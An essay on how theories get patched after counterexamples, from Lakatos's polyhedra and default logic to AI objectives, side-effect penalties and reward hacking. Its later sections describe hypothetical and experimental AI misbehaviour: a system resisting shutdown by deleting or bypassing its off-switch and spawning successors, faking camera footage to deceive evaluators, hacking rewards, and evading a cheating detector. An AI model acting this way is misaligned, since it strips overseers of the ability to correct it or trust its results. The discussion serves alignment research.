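A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if such a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave what looked like a proof for all polyhedra:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so its total should be 1.
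2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, told what happened next as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in footnotes. One pupil describes a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The next counterexample is a square picture frame with a joint at each corner, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, for a total of 0. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published both counterexamples soon after Cauchy's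 proof. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them.

One of Lakatos's pupils replies that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron, since a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Another pupil then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface with a total of 3. The first pupil adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge, and the exchange continues through several more definitions. Lakatos called this monster-barring. One pupil jokingly suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The formula would then be trivially true, like "knowledge is true belief with warrant".

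Other pupils accept the exceptions and list them. They then claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra "without cavities or tunnels", until someone notices the joined pyramids. In the real history, Lhuilier and his editor both thought that his list of exceptions was complete, but about twenty years later someone published the joined pyramids. A more cautious pupil restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. That is probably safe, but it leaves out many dented solids for which the formula also holds.

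In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the teacher's method is to find the step of the proof that fails. The picture frame can't be stretched flat after one face is removed, so the teacher adds the condition that the polyhedron can be. A pupil answers with a small cube standing on a larger one, which meets this condition but has a total of 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The top of the larger cube is a ring-shaped face, and a single line across a ring does not cut it in two, so the second step of the proof fails. The teacher then adds the condition that no face has a hole in it.

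These clauses are better than "having broad nails" because they explain why the formula fails where it does. Philosophers repairing the analysis of knowledge could not easily write such clauses, because nobody had derived the justified true belief analysis from a proof whose steps they could inspect. Thomson came closer when she found that the argument against unhooking the violinist depended on confusing two different rights.

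But the teacher's theorem still excludes too much. Replacing the front and back of the jointed picture frame with single ring-shaped faces gives a shape with 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces. Its total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, although it breaks both of the theorem's conditions.

### Counting the holes

At this point one of Lakatos's pupils proposes asking what the total is for any polyhedron, instead of which polyhedra have a total of 2. Two separate cubes have a combined total of 4. Gluing them together by one face removes the two glued faces. It also merges the glued corners and edges, but in equal numbers, which doesn't change the total, so the new solid has a total of 2. Gluing two U-shaped solids together at both ends removes four faces, leaving a total of 0, and forms a ring with a tunnel through it. Each further tunnel made this way lowers the total by another 2.

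A hole in a face has the opposite effect. A line drawn from the hole to the outer rim adds an edge without adding a face, and so lowers the total by 1. Before anyone drew the line, the total must have been 1 higher than for a face without a hole. For a single closed surface, then,

V − E + F = 2 − 2h + r

where h is the number of tunnels and r is the number of holes in the faces. If a solid has a cavity, the totals for its inner and outer surfaces are added together.

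| Solid | V − E + F, by counting | h | r | 2 − 2h + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Picture frame with joints | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture frame without joints | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Small cube on a large one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The formula also works for solids that weren't used to construct it. A brick with three square holes through it has 32 corners, 48 edges and 18 faces, and 32 − 48 + 18 is 2. It has three tunnels and six holes in its faces, so the formula gives 2 − 6 + 6, which is also 2.

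It also answers the original question, since it implies that a polyhedron with a single surface has a total of 2 if and only if r is twice h. This condition is an analysis in the strict sense, but it would have been hard to find by excluding awkward solids one at a time.

Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, explains why tunnels matter. Bağçe and Başkent (2009) point out in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* that the picture frame can be inflated only into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and that stretching cannot turn a torus into a sphere. As long as no face has a hole in it, the total depends only on the kind of surface, not on how someone divides it into faces. The total is 2 for anything that inflates into a sphere and 0 for anything that inflates into a torus.

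The list of exceptions was useful. Lhuilier had already guessed almost the same formula from his own list, since the formula counts the cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces he had listed. But Lakatos notes that Lhuilier could not prove the part about tunnels, and that his formula fails when tunnels branch, because it is then unclear how many there are.

Topology still has definitions that exclude awkward cases. A cylinder has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Topologists reply, much as the monster-barring pupil did, that an edge has to end at corners. But they can also repair the count by drawing a straight line down the side with a corner at each end, which makes the total 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

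### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" is a useful rule even though penguins don't. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety flies, and you take it back when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic can't represent this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Around 1980 AI researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. According to John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, they didn't know that philosophers had already studied such reasoning. The theory of knowledge also took its concept of a defeater from that earlier work.

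The researchers needed these logics to describe change. Suppose a program contains the information that John woke up and then ate breakfast. It can't deduce that he is still awake unless someone adds a rule that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep, and it would need a similar rule for almost every combination of a fact and an event. John McCarthy instead proposed a single default, that facts stay as they are unless something abnormal happens. The program should then assume as few abnormalities as possible.

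Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person with it. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as an abnormality because the person stops being alive. Everyone expects the person to die, but there are two ways to complete the story with only one abnormality:

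- The gun stays loaded while the killer waits, and the person dies.
- The gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and the person survives.

McCarthy's logic allows only conclusions that hold in both versions, so it can't show whether the person is dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same fault in two other logics, including one that McDermott had helped invent.

Researchers quickly proposed patches. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the version in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the early unloading. Vladimir Lifschitz extended McCarthy's logic so that users could specify such a preference. Hanks and McDermott thought that Shoham's rule captured the simple idea that facts persist, but pointed out that after several years it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that researchers chose the new axioms to produce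 answers they had already justified in some other way.

Shoham's preference also has odd results when one reasons backwards. Suppose the killer waits twice and the person turns out to have survived. The preference implies that the gun became unloaded during the second wait, although the story gives no reason to choose the second over the first. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) wrote that there were already so many responses to the problem that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute. Their own response was based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

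### The burglar and the earthquake

Burglars set off burglar alarms, and so do earthquakes. Someone might write this as two default rules: if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar, and if there is an earthquake, the alarm sounds. But then anyone who hears about an earthquake should conclude that there is a burglar. This can be fixed by adding an exception that there is no burglar if the alarm sounds during an earthquake. That exception then needs its own exception for cases where there is also a broken window with muddy footprints under it.

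A Bayesian network, a method that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, represents the same situation with arrows from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from "burglary" to "alarm" and another from "earthquake" to "alarm". Each cause has a probability, and the alarm has a probability for each combination of causes. Suppose, for illustration, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in 1,000, independently of each other. A burglary sets off the alarm 90 per cent of the time and an earthquake 20 per cent of the time. A million nights would then look roughly like this:

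| | Nights | Chance of an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary only | 999 | 90% | 899 |
| Earthquake only | 999 | 20% | 200 |
| Both | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| Neither | 998,001 | 0.01% | 100 |

Of about 1,200 alarms, 900 happen during a burglary, so if you hear the alarm, the probability of a burglary is 75 per cent. If you then learn that there has been an earthquake, only the second and third rows remain, and the probability falls to less than half of one per cent without anyone having to write an exception for earthquakes.

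You can use the same numbers to answer questions that nobody had in mind when choosing them. If you hear the alarm, the probability of an earthquake is about 17 per cent. If the police then catch a burglar in your kitchen, that probability drops to about 0.1 per cent, because the burglar is enough to explain the alarm.

A network can also handle the Yale shooting. Suppose a loaded gun has a 99 per cent chance of staying loaded through each wait. With one wait, the person has a 99 per cent chance of dying. If there are two waits and the person survives, the gun is about equally likely to have become unloaded during either. If the wait lasts for years, one can lower the 99 per cent.

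Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the alarm as an example in Arbital's *Patch resistance*. He calls the nonmonotonic logics an "endless nightmare of special cases", which arose because researchers did not yet know how to represent the structure that causal models capture. He takes this as a warning to people who hope to fix an AI system's objectives with patches.

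He is right about the alarm, but the network does not remove all the work of adding exceptions. If a cat can also set off the alarm, someone has to think of the cat, add an arrow and estimate more probabilities. But they need not write rules for what to conclude about the burglar when there is a cat, or a cat and an earthquake, because those conclusions follow from the calculation.

Researchers also kept repairing the logics, which people still use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes applications to law, conflicting obligations and the meaning of sentences such as "birds fly", and cites work as recent as 2024. One influential approach, introduced by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, represents a debate as a set of arguments that attack one another. A group of these arguments is acceptable if none of them attacks another in the group and together they attack every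 argument that attacks one of them. This approach suits a court better than a network would, because a judge who decides that fraud makes a contract void is applying an exception to a rule, not estimating how often fraudulent contracts turn out to be void.

Bayesian networks therefore ended the cycle of amendment for reasoning about uncertain causes, but the logics survived, with repairs, for reasoning about rules that people make. Yudkowsky leaves out the logics' survival in his version of the history.

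### What the theories of knowledge and harm had

Both cycles ended with a new concept that the original theory lacked. Euler's formula counted only corners, edges and faces, while the later formula also counts tunnels. The default rules connected an alarm directly to a burglar, while a network represents what causes what. With the new concepts, the old exceptions became ordinary cases. For example, the later formula gives the correct total for both the picture frame (0) and the cube (2).

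The theory of knowledge had many new concepts, including causal connection, defeaters, safety and success through skill, and some of them handled cases they weren't designed for. But a safety theorist can decide which cases are close after seeing which answer is needed, whereas anyone who counts the tunnels in a picture frame gets one, whatever total they hope for. Kamm has freedom similar to the safety theorist's when she decides which threats to the five people count as different threats.

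The mathematicians could also check their claims without settling the disputed case. Someone who thinks the picture frame is a monster can still count its vertices, edges and faces, and a proof shows why vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 0. For a network, one can compare the predicted probabilities with a record of alarms and burglaries. The logics of default reasoning were weaker here. According to the encyclopedia, Wolfgang Spohn complained that Pollock's system could appeal only to intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond. Spohn compared it to the early logic of necessity and possibility, when C. I. Lewis could propose several sets of axioms but had no independent way to check them. Saul Kripke and others later provided one.

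Philosophers of knowledge can also prove results, as Dutant and Rosenkranz did about the safety condition on knowledge. A proof shows what a condition implies, but only verdicts about cases can show whether the condition fits knowledge. The same is true of principles about harm.

Finally, the mathematicians and AI researchers could change the question. Lakatos's pupils stopped asking which solids have a total of 2, and Pearl asked how probable a burglary is instead of whether one may assume it. Williamson similarly stopped asking what knowledge consists of and asked what it explains. But answering the new question about polyhedra also answered the old one, while Williamson's new question leaves the disagreement about Henry and the barn unresolved.

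In ethics, Fried proposed replacing trolley cases with questions about risk, and Thomson eventually decided that there was no trolley problem to solve. But an ethical question is harder to drop than the question of which solids have a total of 2, because some of the people who ask it have to act on the answer. A surgeon with five dying patients still needs to know whether killing one person to save them is permissible.

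## The argument that patched AI objectives fail in the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the problems with early default logics as a warning about patched AI objectives. He expects the patches to fail because of how AI systems search for options. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, he argues that if designers forbid the best option a system has found, the system will probably switch to the most similar option they have not forbidden.

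### The best option outside the penalty

Let U be the score that a system maximises, and let X be the option with the highest score. The designers think X is bad, so they describe a set of options B that contains X, and subtract a penalty P from the score of everything in B. The system now maximises U − P. If the penalty is large enough, the system chooses the option outside B with the highest U.

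After a patch penalizes a bad option X heavily enough to rule it out, the system chooses the highest-scoring option that remains, which need not be any better than X. Options that resemble X often score highly for the same reason X did. If the patch misses even one bad option that scores higher than every acceptable one, the system will still choose something bad. Suppose that giving people heroin scores 90, giving them cocaine scores 85 and telling them jokes scores 20. A penalty of 100 for heroin lowers its score to −10, and cocaine becomes the highest-scoring option. A penalty of 3 would have left heroin in first place, so the size of the penalty matters as well as its wording. In this case the patch didn't prevent the new failure, but it didn't cause it either, because the original objective already ranked cocaine far above jokes.

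In Yudkowsky's main example, a system has the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Then its programmers make it more capable, and it starts to consider new options. The programmers see each of its early plans in time to add a penalty.

| What the system plans | What the programmers penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The system giving people heroin |
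| Give people cocaine | Giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that is not on the list | The system forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay people to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for good psychiatric hospitals |
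| Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | AI systems persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies | Nothing, because the system can now prevent changes to its goal |

After the sixth patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems to behave well. The next bad plan appears only when the system becomes more capable, so good behaviour soon after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked. Without the exception for hospitals, the fifth patch's penalty on forced treatment by anyone would have given the system a reason to close psychiatric hospitals.

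Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the system searches for whatever leads to its goal, so when designers block one route it can find another. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the nearby options. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that might have the same effect as heroin. Third, the designers have no complete specification of what they want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching their definition of a good position.

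Telling a system to make people happy, but not in any weird and worthless way, would work if the system had our whole concept of what is worthless. But a single word can stand for something very complicated. "Poisonous" is one word, yet separating the poisonous molecules from the rest would take a very long description. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of "worthless", so a few patches or labelled examples are unlikely to cover it. He would prefer to give systems a list of approved kinds of action instead of a growing list of forbidden ones. Designers who did this would give up many good options for the sake of safety, like the cautious pupil who restricted Euler's formula to convex solids.

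In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something with ad hoc exclusions, because the plan looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred designs would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. Some researchers still propose patches, though usually to objectives learned from data. For example, *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes lowering a learned reward around behaviour that people or automatic checks have flagged.

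### Two sources of patch resistance

Arbital calls a problem patch-resistant if simple solutions tend to make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. One reason a problem can be patch-resistant is that what people want is complex, as in the happiness example.

Patches also fail because some behaviour helps with almost any goal. Suppose designers give a system a shutdown function, and the system deletes it because it can achieve more by staying on. They penalise deleting the function or preventing it from working. The system then writes a new function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and the system builds a second system to continue its work while the first is off. A better definition of happiness would not solve this problem, because even a system that understood happiness perfectly could expect to produce more of it by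 staying on.

### Eurisko's fleets

A well-known anecdote about patches comes from a war game of the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Players had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits and over a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships. Most players brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 tournament.

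The fleet exploited gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first such hit still left enough crew, at 100. The fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again.

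The organisers banned repairs for 1982, which made the tiny ship nearly useless. Eurisko designed another fleet and won again. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, writes that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship sinking itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. In an interview for Johnson (1984), *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat recalled that the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and told him afterwards that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

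Lenat is the main source for this story, but a February 1982 draft of the rule changes supports parts of it. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, proposed dropping repairs and making it possible to hit every ship. He also wanted a more specific ban on robots, because many human players were also trying to exploit the rules by using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots.

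The anecdote fits Yudkowsky's argument less well than it seems. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were fast and had no armour, which made them almost the opposite of the 1981 ships, so Eurisko did not move to the strategy nearest the one the organisers had blocked. The organisers were also patching the rules of the game rather than the program's objective, which was to win, exactly as Lenat wanted. Eurisko also had help from Lenat, who reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, removed ideas he thought were bad, and gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

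Johnson describes a smaller incident that is closer to a faulty objective. Eurisko gave each of its rules of thumb a numerical rating of its worth, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's rating kept rising. The rule found the most highly rated new concepts and recorded itself as their creator, but did nothing useful.

### Looking for failures on paper

Some researchers use the cycle of proposal and counterexample deliberately, before anyone builds a system. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes proposing a way to train an AI system and then trying to tell a plausible story in which the system deceives people and resists correction. He looks for a better algorithm if the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely.

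He starts with a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate most highly. In his story of how this fails, the system finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and produce a convincing film of a wonderful future. So he considers training AI assistants to help people evaluate plans. But the system may have learned to predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, in a way too complex to divide into steps the assistants could check. People would then still be unable to tell that someone had tampered with the cameras.

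Christiano's third proposal is to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions. In the story against it, the best model describes only atoms. It can predict the videos without mentioning people or cameras, so adding facts about them would make it more complicated without improving its predictions. He found that this story was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom in a world that contains the computer itself, but he could repair it by supposing that the model used concepts simpler than ours, or just alien to us. A failure story, like a philosopher's counterexample, has to describe something possible, and its author may have to amend it.

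The process could end with an exact algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that passes this test at 25 to 50 per cent. The process could also end with a general account of why every algorithm fails, much as Zagzebski's argument covered a whole class of definitions. Christiano compares his method to early work on cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He expects at best some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a problem, not a proof of safety.

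Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, discusses the method in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. A Builder makes proposals and a Breaker looks for counterexamples, which Demski says is, to an extent, "just the ordinary philosophical method". He thinks of it as a cooperative game, in which the Breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the Breaker can find only fiddly technical objections, Demski considers that a good sign, because it suggests the basic plan is plausible. The sign isn't very reliable, though, since he admits that a Breaker may suspect a whole plan is doomed and still be able to find only small faults in it.

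One commenter objects that Breakers push researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" by treating speculative dangers as established. Philosophers may have made a similar mistake when they added conditions to handle the fake-barn case. Demski replies that a Builder can answer a counterexample by arguing that it is improbable or by testing the assumption behind it. But he is reluctant to rely on such tests, because today's systems may not show how more capable systems will behave.

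### Where the two cycles differ

Unlike a philosopher's critic, a system that maximises U often finds mistakes without looking for them, because it is more likely to choose an option that U overrates. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the human example of IBM paying programmers per line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines than they needed.

Philosophers look both for analyses that are too weak and for analyses that are too strong, but a system that maximises U finds only one kind of fault, because it passes over good options that U underrates. For example, if a penalty on psychoactive drugs also stops a medical system from recommending an anaesthetic, the system will recommend something else, and people may not realise that the penalty is too broad.

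Designers have one advantage over philosophers, which is that an objective only has to be right about the options available to the system, while even an imaginary county of fake barns can refute an analysis of knowledge. If the system can't invent new drugs, a gap in the objective's wording about new drugs does no harm yet.

Philosophers usually publish the counterexamples they find, but when an AI system finds a fault in its objective, someone else has to notice. In the happiness story, the programmers notice just in time six times. If programmers can detect only some failures, penalizing those may encourage the ones they can't detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties on detectable cheating led to cheating that the detector missed.

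The failures also differ in how much harm they do. The simple no-defeater condition was wrong about Mrs Grabit, but that harmed nobody, and philosophers could keep trying new conditions for decades. Designers can also work by trial and error as long as the failures are small and reversible, but the programmers in Yudkowsky's story can't reverse their last failure.

The cycle of counterexample and amendment could end, in philosophy or in AI, if there were a simple analysis or specification to find. Arbital suggests that mathematical ability has something like a common core, so a system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture by itself could probably also work out Gödel's theorem. Human values may have no such core, in which case a system could get one part right and still get the others wrong. Williamson argues that knowledge has no analysis, yet children learn to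 use the word "know". If he is right, people can learn a concept that nobody can define, and perhaps AI systems can too.

Designers can also choose an easier target. If they can't specify human happiness, they can build a system that organises files and asks before it does anything else. A philosopher who defined something easier than knowledge would not have solved the original problem. But philosophers find it easier to accept an odd result. A utilitarian can conclude that the surgeon may kill the young man for his organs without anyone acting on that conclusion, whereas a system that acts on its objective carries out the odd result.

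### Learning from the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests treating patches as examples from which a system could learn. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and they add a patch each time. Ideally, the robot would work out what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hopes that a system could generalize much further, and might infer that it should not imprison small children from rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people. He also worries that it might learn to manipulate the people who give it the patches.

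One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" is a simple rule that fits all its experience. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but his suggestion addresses a weakness in Yudkowsky's example, where the programmers write every penalty by hand and the system never uses earlier penalties to predict what they will object to next.

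Joe Carlsmith expects very capable systems to understand how people would extend their concepts to new cases. He thinks making the systems act on that understanding will be harder. If so, a system could learn from patches exactly what its designers mean and still have no reason to comply.

### How much pressure a concept has to withstand

Carlsmith also argues that the concepts in a system's instructions only have to withstand the optimisation that the system actually applies to them, not every possible attempt to exploit them. A system that tries to be as honest as possible may end up at strange borderline cases of honesty, while one that simply avoids lying puts less pressure on the concept. He adds that it doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognise that the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, is bad, while many borderline cases have lower stakes.

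Designers can also limit the pressure directly. Demski gives the example of a quantilizer, which picks at random from the high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It might pick from the top 1 per cent of the options that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would produce. If one in a million of that source's options would be disastrous, the chance that the quantilizer picks a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000, even if they are all in the top 1 per cent. This limit holds however badly the designers have written the objective. But if they seek better results by restricting it to the top 1 in 100,000, the limit rises to one in ten.

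The reply to Carlsmith is that the pressure grows as systems become more capable. Arbital warns that an objective patched until it works at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one. More training can have a similar effect. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), one repaired objective for monitoring glucose gave worse results when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

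Carlsmith's standard allows for this, because designers could test and repair the objective again at each level. That works only if they discover each failure while they can still correct the system. He suggests first building systems for tasks that don't require such an exact understanding of human concepts, and then using them to help with the harder problems. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because even these early systems may be able to manipulate people in ways that people don't understand.

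## What happened when AI objectives were patched

Designers who want a robot to carry a box across a room without damaging anything could add a penalty for breaking the vase, then one for scratching the table, and so on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to replace such lists with one general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. At each step, their agent received

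task reward − β × d

where d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent walks round a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the reward any other way. The hard part was choosing the baseline.

### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. Nobody can restore an eaten dish, so the meal counts as a disturbance even though the agent didn't cause it. Under two of the three ways of measuring d, the agent took the dish off the belt on the way to its goal. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, so the penalty caused this fault.

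A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But in another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a disturbance at every later step. Under most versions of this penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

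*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized at most once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But a comparison one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Both teams therefore compared two forecasts, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing, and assumed that it does nothing afterwards in either case.

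With this amendment and a good choice of d, the agent avoided the faults that Krakovna and colleagues had tested for. They also described a case in which it would fail. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss another case in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door and is not reduced when it closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it. The second baseline would have given the agent a reason. According to Lindner and colleagues, finding a baseline that encourages closing the door but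 not putting the rescued vase back is an unsolved problem.

In the table below, a fault is new if an agent with no penalty would usually have avoided it.

| Baseline | Case that breaks it | Fault | What handles the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The sushi | New | No penalty |
| Doing nothing from the start | The rescued vase | New | No penalty, or the starting state |
| Doing nothing for one step | The vase put on the belt | Old | Doing nothing from the start |
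| The same, with forecasts | The coffee in the car | Old | The starting state |
| The same, with forecasts | The open door | Old | Doing nothing from the start |

### Attainable utility

Researchers also had to repair the distance d. The simplest version measures only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't, so breaking a hundred more adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how much the agent had reduced its ability to reach each possible state, averaged over all states.

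Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. For n such goals, the penalty for an action a is

|Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ(a) is the best score the agent could still expect on goal i after doing a. The designers don't need to know which goal they should have given the agent. If they later find a mistake in its objective, an agent that has kept its ability to pursue many goals can probably still pursue the corrected one. In the experiments, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

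This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Once an agent is shut down it can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve other goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In tests with the second baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losing the ability to reach states or achieve goals disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change in that ability did not. They also pointed out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making useful changes.

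The version of Turner's agent that learned without a model of its environment still failed the off-switch test. Suppose one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each future step counts 0.4 per cent less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now but disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. This is the delayed-effects problem again, and comparing forecasts instead makes the penalty large.

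Lindner and colleagues object more generally that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes something large, such as the weather. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may allow real damage. The problem worsens as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) built on Turner's method by adjusting the penalty's weight during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

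### When a simplified reward is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when designers can safely optimise a proxy, which is a simpler reward used in place of the true reward that represents what they want. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

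In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If they also give a reward of 1 for the bedroom, the proxy no longer ranks any two sets of rooms in the wrong order, even though the kitchen still earns no reward. But if they give a reward of 3 for the bedroom, they correct the original mistake and make a new one, because the proxy now ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together.

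A proxy reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe only if the robot's choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Cleaning the kitchen and tossing the coin for the attic has an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true value of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

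The first theorem generalises this. It applies when there are finitely many states and actions, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and, for at least one available policy, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities is also available. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value.

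The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums don't increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This can happen even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

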